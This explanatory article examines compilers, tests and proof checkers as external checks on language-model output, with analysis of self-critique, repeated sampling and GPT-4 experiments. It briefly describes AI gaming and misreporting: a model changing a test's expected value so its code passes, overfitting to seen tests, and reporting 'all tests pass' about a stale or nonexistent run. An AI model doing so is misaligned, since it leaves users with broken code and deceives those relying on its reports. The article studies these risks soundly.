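# Compilers, tests and proof checkers as external oracles for language models

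## Compilers, tests and proof checkers as external oracles

An external oracle is a checker whose result does not depend on the assessment of the language model that produced the answer. Compilers, test suites and proof checkers are examples. Language models, which are programs trained to continue text, now write software and mathematical proofs, where a single wrong symbol can make a fluent answer incorrect. A model can look for mistakes by rereading its own answer, which is called self-critique, but this adds no new information from outside the model. It can also use an external oracle such as a compiler, which rejects an invalid program even if the model rates the program as correct.

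"Checker" is the broader term for any program, person or model that evaluates an answer. Every checker uses a specification of what counts as correct, which can be a formula, a list of expected outputs or a sentence in English.

The term "test oracle" comes from software testing. Howden, in *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles*, traces it to his own 1978 paper, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, gives the same date. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker suggested that programs with no available oracle could be tested by writing a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, to compare against. In a 1981 passage that the testing blog DevelopSense quotes, Howden called the oracle an "external mechanism" and included tables, hand-calculated values and informal requirements among its forms. He meant external to the program under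 test. When a language model does the work, the oracle must also be external to the model, so a table of expected values doesn't qualify if the model filled it in.

If someone asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list `xs`, the model might answer with `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`. This expression sorts the list, halves its length, rounds down, and takes the element at that position, counting from zero. On [1, 2, 3] it correctly gives 2. On [1, 2, 3, 4] it gives 3, while the usual convention is to average the two middle values, which gives 2.5. According to the Python documentation's *statistics* page, Python's own `median` function follows that convention, `median_low` returns the smaller of the two middle values, and `median_high` returns the larger. The model's expression gives the same result as `median_high`, so whether it is wrong depends on which median the person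 wanted.

### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it accepts only answers that meet its specification, and complete if it accepts all such answers. Barr and colleagues express these properties using an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right verdict. For a checker D and a behaviour *a*, soundness is D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), and completeness is G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*). An unsound checker accepts some wrong answers (false acceptances), and an incomplete checker rejects some right ones (false rejections).

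Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. Meyer points out in *Soundness and completeness* that a checker that rejects everything is sound and a checker that accepts everything is complete. Achieving both is hard, and Rice's theorem rules it out in general for most interesting properties of programs.

Tests and proofs have opposite weaknesses. If every expected value in a test suite is right, every correct median function passes, so the suite is complete. But a function that goes wrong only on lists outside the suite also passes, so the suite is not sound. Howden uses the term "necessity oracle" for a check that can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. DevelopSense gives the example of a cosine of 4.2, which is wrong whatever the angle. A check that the median lies between the smallest and largest elements works the same way, and an output of 3 passes it.

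Howden's sufficiency oracle does the reverse, confirming some correct outputs and leaving the rest undecided. A proof checker works in roughly the same way for programs. It accepts a valid proof that a program meets its specification, but it cannot confirm an equally correct program whose author failed to find a proof.

Program analysts do not all use "sound" in this way, which causes confusion. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces the word to logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments. In bug detection, the word means the ability to detect every error of a certain class. The two meanings agree if the absence of warnings counts as acceptance of the program. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, defines a sound analysis as one whose claim implies the truth. For a tool that looks for data races (clashes between parts of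 a program that run at the same time), the claim is that the races it reports are real. The tool is therefore sound under his definition if it raises no false alarms, even if it misses many races. By that usage, a test suite with correct expected values is a sound bug finder but an unsound checker of programs. Smaragdakis also notes that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder.

### What each tool decides

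A compiler or type checker decides whether a program is well formed, meaning that it follows the grammar of the language and, in a typed language, that each operation suits the type of value it receives. Python's compile step checks little beyond grammar. If the model had written `len(xs)/2`, with one slash, the list index would have been a floating-point number. Python would have compiled the function and then stopped with an error on the first run, whereas a separate type checker would have caught the mistake beforehand. The model's actual function passes both the compile step and the type checker.

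*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) illustrates how little successful compilation establishes about a program. To test C compilers at the computer maker Digital, McKeeman and his colleagues generated random C programs at seven levels of quality, from strings of arbitrary characters up through syntactically correct and type-correct programs. At the fifth level, the programs followed all the rules that a compiler can check without running them, and most compiled and ran. But they had no purpose, and a large percentage of them terminated abnormally, typically on a division by zero.

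Type checkers guarantee different things in different languages. In a language with a sound type system, a well-typed program produces no type errors when it runs. According to Xie and colleagues, the designers of C and C++ deliberately chose weaker guarantees because they expected full soundness to sacrifice too much usability and speed.

A test run shows which outputs a program gave for particular inputs, on one machine, on one occasion. Checking an output also requires an expected value, which the run itself does not supply. McKeeman calls evaluating the result "the ugliest problem in testing". He notes that a harness that reruns old tests can confirm that a result has not changed, but that this is useless unless somebody knows the result was correct.

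In the median example, whether the function passes depends on the test's expected value. The function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so it fails a test that expects 2.5. If the model writes the test from its own misreading of the task, the test expects 3 and the function passes. Testing more lists of odd length would not help, because both readings of "median" give the same answer for them.

Even when a test's expected value is right, a program can pass the test and still be incorrect. Bernot (1991) holds that a set of tests can be evaluated only together with hypotheses about the program, which express the gap between passing the tests and being correct. Here the hypothesis might be that a function that handles one list of even length handles them all. This is plausible, but the test run does not establish it.

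Differential testing avoids the need for expected values by running the new program and a trusted reference program on the same inputs and comparing the results. In McKeeman's version, a generator produces millions of test cases, several compilers process each one, and a person looks only at the cases where the results differ. A difference does not show which program is wrong, and sometimes neither is, because the C standard allows more than one behavior in certain places. To remove cases in which the test program itself broke the rules, McKeeman's team regenerated each one with a check around every arithmetic operation and discarded it if a check failed. The median function has a small version of the problem. On [3, 3], it returns the integer 3 and Python's `median` returns 3.0, which differ if the tester compares printed text but not if the tester compares numbers.

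The model's function would fail a comparison with Python's `median` at the first even-length list whose two middle values differ, but it would agree with `median_high` on every non-empty list. The reference is therefore the specification. Muehlboeck and Henzinger describe a closely related technique for monitoring programs as they run, in which the specification is likewise "implicitly given by a second program".

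Agreement between two programs is also weak evidence of correctness if they share a mistake. Howden tested a program that totalled financial records by account and sometimes failed to detect where one account ended and the next began. When he built a second program as an oracle, he had the test generator supply the number of records in each account so that the second program could not repeat the error. He ended up preferring a necessity oracle, which took less work and easily found the bug, though it only compared the number of reports in the output with the numbers of records and account groups in the input.

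A proof checker checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this. A checked proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test run can do.

One definition of the median that statisticians use requires at least half the elements of a list to be no greater than the median and at least half to be no smaller. The model's function returns a value that meets this definition for every non-empty list. Let the list have *n* elements, and let *k* be *n*/2 rounded down, so that the function returns the element at position *k* of the sorted list, counting from 0. The elements at positions 0 to *k* are no greater than the result, and there are *k* + 1 of them, which is more than half. The elements from position *k* to the end are no smaller, and there are *n* − *k* of them, which is at least half. A proof checker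 would correctly accept a formal version of this argument.

For [1, 2, 3, 4], though, the statement holds for 2, 3 and every value in between. Someone who wanted 2.5 now has a valid theorem about a function that returns 3. To fix this, the statement needs a clause requiring the mean of the two middle values when the length is even. The model's function doesn't satisfy this stronger statement, so a sound checker would reject any proof that it does.

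A second gap lies between the mathematical description of the function, which the proof is about, and the Python code that runs. Barr and colleagues list a version of this gap among the standing difficulties of formal specifications. A formal model's output is abstract, so someone has to specify which concrete outputs of the program it corresponds to.

### The loop of proposing, checking and revising

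A model that can use tools works in a loop. It proposes an answer, here the one-line median function. It then writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a command, such as one that runs the tests. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and adds the output to the text the model continues from. Here the output shows that the function returned 3 instead of 2.5. The model revises the function to average the two middle values of an even-length list, calls the tool again, reads that the test passes, and tells the user that the function works.

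In self-critique, the model rereads and revises its own code without calling a tool. It can catch a slip this way, such as a forgotten call to `sorted`, but it is much less likely to catch a misreading of the task, because it will probably judge the function by the same misreading.

The tool's verdict is independent of the model only while the tool is running. Before the run, the model chooses the check and writes the specification, and afterwards it reads the output and reports the result.

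The model does not have to run the most informative check. It can stop after compiling the median function, or after testing it on [1, 2, 3] and getting the correct answer, 2. Both results are accurate, but neither reveals the fault.

If the model also writes the test or the formal statement, its understanding of the task goes into the specification. The test that expects 3 arises this way, even though the coding is careful and the tool works correctly. Barr and colleagues credit Alan Turing with first identifying the need to separate the tester from the developer. A model that writes both the function and its test removes that separation, even though a real program runs the test.

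Interpreting the output also requires judgement. A failed test shows that the program and the test don't match, but not which one is wrong. The survey describes the same ambiguity in DAISTS, an early system that checked the code implementing a data type against equations about that type. A mismatch meant a fault in either the code or the equation. If a test reports "expected 2.5, got 3", the model can repair the function, or it can decide that the test is wrong and change 2.5 to 3. The test passes after either edit. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls oracles heuristic devices, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision. The model can therefore reasonably consider that the test might be wrong, but it has no external check on that question.

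The model's final report may be all that the person sees. "All tests pass" can be true when the only test uses a list of three elements. It can also describe a run from before the final edit, or one that never took place.

An engineer can remove some of this reliance on the model. A script can run the tests after the model has finished and act on the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, so the result doesn't depend on how the model reads or reports it. A person can also write the tests and keep them where the model cannot change them. That person then chooses the check and supplies much of the specification. Writing the specification takes the most effort. Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners write test plans but often no specification. A request for "a median", for example, doesn't say what should happen when the list has an even number of elements,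 so the model has to choose.

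## What theory says about checks that can err

A model that rereads its answer reprocesses information it already had. A compiler or a test run adds information from outside the model, because the result depends on the rules of the language and on what the program does when it runs. The model may have been wrong about either.

A model that has written 17 × 24 = 398 may well get 408 if it redoes the multiplication, because it has all the information it needs. But if its program calls a function that has been removed from the user's version of a library, rereading the program won't reveal which version is installed. Running the program once will show that the call fails.

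Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. Let X be the unknown fact, M everything the model has to work with (its trained parameters and the prompt), and Y any text the model computes from M. If Y depends on X only through M, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A critique is another Y, and so is a critique of that critique. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to models that train repeatedly on their own outputs. It notes that ground-truth verification breaks the inequality's assumption, because the verdict adds information about X that did not pass through M.

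The inequality limits how much information a model has, but the model may use only part of it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes self-improvement as a computational gain rather than a statistical one, in which the model extracts knowledge it already has but can't easily access.

Self-checking stops working when a model can't recognise the correct fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained four families of open models, at two sizes each, on invented facts such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, so self-checking can help with a half-learned fact. With too little exposure, they could do neither. Commercial models showed the same stages on real data, but they never fully reached the stage where both abilities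 are reliable for winning lottery numbers, which get little sustained coverage. A model that can neither recall nor recognise a fact needs to be given it. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judge flagged a wrong answer only after it was also shown three source passages.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

There is still good reason to expect self-critique to work, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with one multiplication. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no program can solve all of them quickly, although nobody has proved it.

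Language models have a version of this asymmetry. Huang and colleagues show that finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. They drew 50 responses per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the usual shortcut of picking the most likely next word at each step. The method used no outside information, so the improvement came from computation alone.

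*Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the improvement in average quality from reweighting a generator's answers by a verifier's scores. The gap can be positive when a model verifies itself, and probably is in domains where checking is easier. A positive gap requires the model's scores to track correctness and its answers to vary, since a single answer leaves nothing to reweight.

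The theory of NP doesn't guarantee that second condition. Its checks are algorithms that always give the right verdict, whereas a model's judgement is another prediction. A model can predict "correct" for the false equation 83 × 97 = 8,061 without multiplying anything. A model's judgement can also become wrong after being right. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but went on confirming the old one.

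It is also easier to show that a program is wrong than to show that it is right. A single list for which a median function returns the wrong value proves that the function has a bug, but a model's reply that "this looks right" does not prove that the function is correct.

### When revision lowers accuracy

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before revision, *c* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. After one round, the right answers are those that started right and survived, *a*(1 − *d*), plus those that started wrong and got fixed, (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting *a* gives

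change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*

Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right (*a* = 0.8), and revision fixes 20% of the wrong answers (*c* = 0.2) and spoils 10% of the right ones (*d* = 0.1). Revision then fixes 4% of all answers and spoils 8%, so accuracy falls to 76%, even though a wrong answer is twice as likely to be fixed as a right one is to be spoiled. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) attributes this to the base rate, since a model that is usually right has more answers to spoil than to fix. For revision to help, *c* has to be more than four times *d* at 80% accuracy and more than 19 times *d* at 95%.

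If one round of revision lowers accuracy, more rounds do not restore it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) repeats the calculation for a single question and finds that the probability of a correct answer converges to *c*/(*c* + *d*), in the notation used here. If the same rates hold for every question, accuracy in the example falls from 80% to 76%, then 73%, and settles at 67%. A model that started at 50% would rise to 67%, so revision helps only models that start below the limit.

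A sound and complete checker rejects all wrong answers and only those. If the model revises only rejected answers, *d* is zero, and the example gains (1 − 0.8) × 0.2, or 4 points, to reach 84%. Completeness keeps right answers from being rejected, and a test suite with correct expected values is complete. Soundness affects the gain, because a wrong answer that passes is never revised.

The formula treats *c* as fixed, but an external check may also raise *c*. A test message such as "Expected 2.5, got 3" gives the model more information than the prompt "check your work". In self-critique, the model has to find the error as well as fix it, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggle to identify errors in their own reasoning.

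### Repeated sampling and the false acceptance rate

Instead of revising, a system can discard a rejected answer and draw a new one. Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so with a sound and complete checker the chance of success within *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try is independent and has probability *p* of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 65% after ten tries at *p* = 0.1, and about 63% after a hundred tries at *p* = 0.01. Any model with some chance of being right on each try will eventually produce a correct answer, which explains the appeal of the method.

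Now let the checker accept a right answer with probability *s* and a wrong one with probability *f*. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *ps*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. With *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.05, an accepted answer is right 69% of the time at *p* = 0.1 but only 17% of the time at *p* = 0.01. At *p* = 0.01, wrong answers outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so even though the checker rejects 95% of the wrong answers, those it accepts still outnumber the right ones by about five to one.

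A checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *s*/*f*, which is 20 here. For 90% of accepted answers to be right when *p* = 0.01, the multiplier has to be 891, so *f* has to fall to about 0.001.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) combines the two calculations. If the system returns a randomly chosen accepted answer, its chance of success is the probability above multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the *k* attempts. The table applies this to the example, with *s* = 1 throughout.

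| Attempts | *p* = 0.1, *f* = 0 | *p* = 0.1, *f* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.01, *f* = 0 | *p* = 0.01, *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 69% | over 99.9% | 17% |

For a few attempts, the flawed checker does almost as well as the perfect one. By a hundred, it has reached its ceiling.

False rejections do less damage, because the system can try again. If *f* is zero, they only slow it down. If *f* is not zero, they also make accepted answers less reliable. At *p* = 0.1, halving *s* to 0.5 reduces their reliability from 69% to 53%. A system limited to one attempt cannot retry, so each false rejection loses a correct answer. Iyengar examined a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of a set of real software issues in one attempt. When a model judge screened its patches and withheld those it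 rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge also rejected correct patches.

### Early tests of the theory

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem and measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is right. To estimate coverage at *k* attempts, they drew a larger number *N* of answers per problem, counted the correct ones, and computed the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *N* include at least one correct answer.

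Coverage kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues where each repository's own tests check the fixes, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But every model in the small Pythia family scored zero on competitive programming problems even after 10,000 attempts, as the formula predicts when *p* is effectively zero.

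Without an external oracle, most of the gain from extra samples disappeared. On MATH, a set of math word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with the best of three methods for choosing a final answer, majority voting and two that used a scoring model, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting cannot select a correct answer that appears in only one sample out of a hundred.

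The SWE-bench experiment could not detect false acceptances, because the same tests selected and graded the answers. Its success figure therefore includes any wrong patches that passed. Brown and colleagues found other faults in their checkers. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave different results on repeated runs of the same patch. In the competitive programming set, 35 of the 122 problems they could examine had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

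In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) selected programs with the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and graded them with much larger test suites for the same tasks. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited samples, some of these models would remain less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

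They also found that the share of wrong programs among the returned answers grew with the number of attempts, *k*. The formula doesn't depend on *k*, but it describes a single task, and a benchmark mixes tasks with different values of *p*. Suppose half the tasks have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.01, with *f* = 0.05. After one attempt, nearly all the accepted answers come from the easy tasks, and 94% of the accepted answers are right. If the system keeps sampling until every task has an accepted answer, only 58% are right. It solves more tasks this way, but it also returns wrong answers to 42% of all tasks instead of 3%.

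Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect in training data, where heavy sampling on hard problems makes it more likely that a wrong solution passes the filter and enters the data as a good example.

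### What later work adds

Iyengar shows that an average solve rate is also a poor guide to coverage, because problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Iyengar's new analysis uses samples that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, so the model is old.

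The false acceptance rate also varies with the model that produces the answers. On HumanEval's original tests, Iyengar finds that *f* rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs, which small test suites tend to omit.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues plot the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar's *f* is the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises. Both trends can hold at once. As an illustration, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, the formula implies that about 88% of the weak model's passing programs and 97% of the strong model's would be correct, even though the strong model's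 *f* is much higher. Because *f* changes with the model, someone who changes the model has to measure the checker again.

### Errors that generator and judge share

The *f* in the formula is an average over a particular model's wrong answers. If a model checks its own work, its wrong answers are often the ones it judges correct.

Suppose that a model writes functions to compute a median, and that 90% of the wrong ones contain slips, such as a forgotten sort, while 10% come from misreading the task. When the same model judges these functions, it accepts 1% of the slips and all of the misreadings, because it misreads the task again. Its overall *f* is only about 11%, but 92% of the wrong functions it accepts are misreadings. On a task that it misreads every time, *p* is close to 0 and *f* is close to 1, so further samples only produce more accepted errors.

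A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent judges that each accept 5% of wrong answers would both accept the same wrong answer 0.25% of the time. If they share all their errors, the figure stays at 5%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging over judges reduces the errors specific to each one but not the errors they all share.

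The evidence suggests that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as capability rises, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. A more capable judge may therefore catch more errors overall but still miss the ones a capable generator makes.

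Iyengar tested how shared errors affect a panel of eight model judges. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds of being right by only about 1.8. A majority vote of nine calls did no better, accepting 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A panel of judges can therefore help, but shared errors have to be measured in each case.

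The same problem can get into an external oracle through its tests. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a misleading sentence to programming tasks but left the hidden grading tests unchanged. In a task about computing a median, for example, the sentence might imply that lists always have odd length. Models then wrote both the programs and the tests used to choose among them. The share of tests that included an input contradicting the misleading sentence fell by 9.6 to 18.9 percentage points when that sentence was added, with the largest drop in the largest of the three models measured.

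With that largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the system sometimes chose a wrong program even though at least one of its 64 candidates was correct. The misleading sentence raised the share of HumanEval+ tasks where this happened from 4.7% to 12%. These failures became less common when He and colleagues removed the sentence only from the prompt for writing tests and kept the same candidates. This is good evidence that part of the error came through the tests, although the interpreter ran them correctly throughout.

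*DIANOIA* (2026) proves that a judge with non-zero error rates conveys less information about correctness than complete, deterministic execution feedback, so it recommends execution over textual critique. However, the proof depends only on the error rates, so the same reasoning applies to a test suite that accepts some wrong programs. The advantage of using a program as a checker is that its errors have no particular tendency to coincide with the model's, but this advantage shrinks when the model writes the tests.

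### What no checker can do

Some limits would remain even if every judge were independent and every expected value correct. A program that merely stores the expected outputs passes any finite set of tests, so tests alone can close the gap Bernot described between passing and being correct only if they cover every possible input. A computer can quickly try all 65,536 inputs to a function of two 8-bit numbers, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has more than 10^38, which is too many to try.

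A checker might analyze a program's code instead of running it. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits this approach. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program correctly computes the median of a list. Take any program P and any input *x*, and write a new program Q that runs P on *x*, discards the result, and then correctly computes the median of the list it was given. Q is a correct median function if P eventually stops on *x*, and never returns anything if P runs forever. A checker that could always tell whether Q is correct could therefore also tell whether P stops on *x*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program and input.

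The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct answer for every program. It allows a sound checker that rejects whatever it cannot confirm. Test harnesses make a similar compromise when they impose a time limit, since they reject a program that would have finished correctly a second later. A proof checker avoids the problem because it only checks a given proof, which someone else has to find. If a model searches for the proof, the formula for repeated sampling applies with *f* = 0, and a low *p* makes the search longer but doesn't make the result less reliable.

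### What the formulas assume

The sampling formulas assume that attempts at a task are independent and that *p*, *s* and *f* stay fixed. Both assumptions fail once the model sees the checker's output. An error message can raise *p* on the next attempt, but it can also raise *f* if the model adjusts its program to pass the particular tests it has seen. Training on the checker's verdicts can do the same on a larger scale. The formulas can represent either effect, but finding out which is larger requires an experiment.

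These results also do not give the value of *f*. Measuring it requires a better checker than the one being examined. Stroebl and colleagues, and Iyengar in the analysis of HumanEval, treat the extended test suites as the truth, but those suites are finite too. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that any wrong program the larger suite misses would make the gaps they report bigger. A team working on its own software usually has no second suite to compare against, so it cannot estimate its *f* directly.

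In all these formulas, "right" means only that the answer meets the specification. A checker with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0 can therefore still accept a median function that the person did not want.

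## Experiments comparing self-critique with external checkers

Only experiments can show how often a checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In the most direct experiments, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, went through a loop of answering and checking, with either GPT-4 itself or an ordinary program as the checker. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and work from 2025 and 2026 changes some of the conclusions.

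### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on four sets of 100 problems. In the Game of 24, the task is to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. In graph colouring, it is to give each point of a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. The other two sets are planning problems in STRIPS, a formalism that defines each action by the conditions it requires and the effects it has. In Blocksworld, the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same domain with unrelated names.

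A short program can check any answer to these problems exactly. A computer algebra library checked the arithmetic, a loop over the connections checked the colourings, and a plan validator called VAL checked each plan step by step. Stechly and colleagues call these checkers sound, and they are also complete.

In the self-critique condition, a script sent GPT-4 a problem and then asked it to judge its own answer. If GPT-4 accepted the answer, the loop stopped. Otherwise the script added all the answers and critiques so far to the prompt and asked for a new answer, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, the external checker judged the answers and returned only the word "wrong", the first error, or every error. Stechly and colleagues also tested a condition without critiques, in which the script repeated the original prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an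 answer or the attempts ran out.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Majority vote of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| External checker, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| External checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| External checker, all errors | not run | 34% | 83% | 6% |
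| External checker, same prompt, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| External checker, same prompt, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four sets, though only the fall in graph colouring is large enough to rule out chance. False rejections explain most of that fall. In a separate test on colourings of known correctness, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, so the loop kept revising answers that were already right. It accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. In its critiques, GPT-4 typically claimed that two points of the same colour were connected when they were not.

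In the Game of 24, GPT-4 judged 95.5% of randomly generated expressions correctly, but only 71% of the expressions it wrote itself. This fits the idea that a model is worst at spotting its own errors, although random expressions may also be easier to dismiss.

GPT-4's scores rose in every set with an external checker, and most of the gain remained when the model received no feedback. Repeating the same prompt 15 times kept 60% of the best feedback condition's gain in Blocksworld, 70% in the Game of 24 and all of it in graph colouring. Repetition was also cheaper, because the prompt did not grow after each failure. With 25 attempts, it beat every feedback condition in every set except Blocksworld.

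Stechly and colleagues made a similar comparison with Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model scores partial solutions and a search program expands the promising ones. Its published score on the same Game of 24 puzzles is 74%, and it costs about as much as 150 step-by-step answers. Sampling 150 direct answers and selecting among them with the external checker reached 70%.

One result favours self-critique. GPT-4 originally gave its verdicts without any working. When prompted to reason step by step first, it judged Game of 24 answers with 99% accuracy, up from 87%. The self-critique loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, not far below the 38% GPT-4 reached with the external checker. Judging this way took 17 times as many output tokens (the word fragments a model generates), and the same change barely helped in the other three problem sets. Some of GPT-4's failure as a judge therefore came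 from not working the answer through, which matters for newer models that reason at length by default.

### Why Blocksworld was an exception

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, so self-critique did much less damage there. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) had studied this case a year earlier and reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems with a single answer, 55 with self-critique and 88 with feedback from VAL. The two papers come from the same research group and share the figures of 40 and 55, so they are not independent confirmations.

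Even here, GPT-4's approval was an unreliable sign that a plan would work. It accepted 92 of its 100 final plans, but 38 of those were invalid, so 59% of the accepted plans worked.

Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, a false acceptance rate of 84%. This figure exaggerates how readily GPT-4 accepts a bad plan. The loop runs until GPT-4 accepts a plan or the round limit is reached, so nearly every final plan is one that it accepted. In the separate test by Stechly and colleagues, it accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans, or 19%. Even at that rate, GPT-4 will often accept a bad plan within a few rounds, so the output is still unreliable.

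### Reasoning questions and the use of correct labels

Several earlier papers had reported that language models improve their reasoning by criticising it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* shows that in two of these papers the gain depended on using the known correct answers. The software stopped the revision as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model could fix wrong answers but never change a right answer to a wrong one.

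The experiment repeated this procedure, then removed the labels so that the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

| Model and questions | First answer | Labels decide when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
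|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case where it had previously risen. Some of the losses are small. GPT-4 lost 13 questions on GSM8K, where it answered only 200, and it was tested on just 200 in CommonSenseQA and 100 in HotpotQA. GPT-3.5's fall of 34 points on CommonSenseQA is far too large to be chance. The wrong options in that set often look relevant to the question, and a prompt to look for problems pushed the model towards them. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, dropped from 62% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

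Correct-answer labels are a weak substitute for a compiler or a plan validator such as VAL. VAL can check a plan without knowing the solution in advance, but anyone who has the label already has the answer and doesn't need the model. Labels also make multiple-choice questions too easy, because each "wrong" eliminates an option, so Stechly and colleagues avoided such questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about software agents: if an experiment gives an agent error messages from hidden tests that won't be available in use, the results don't show how the agent will perform without them.

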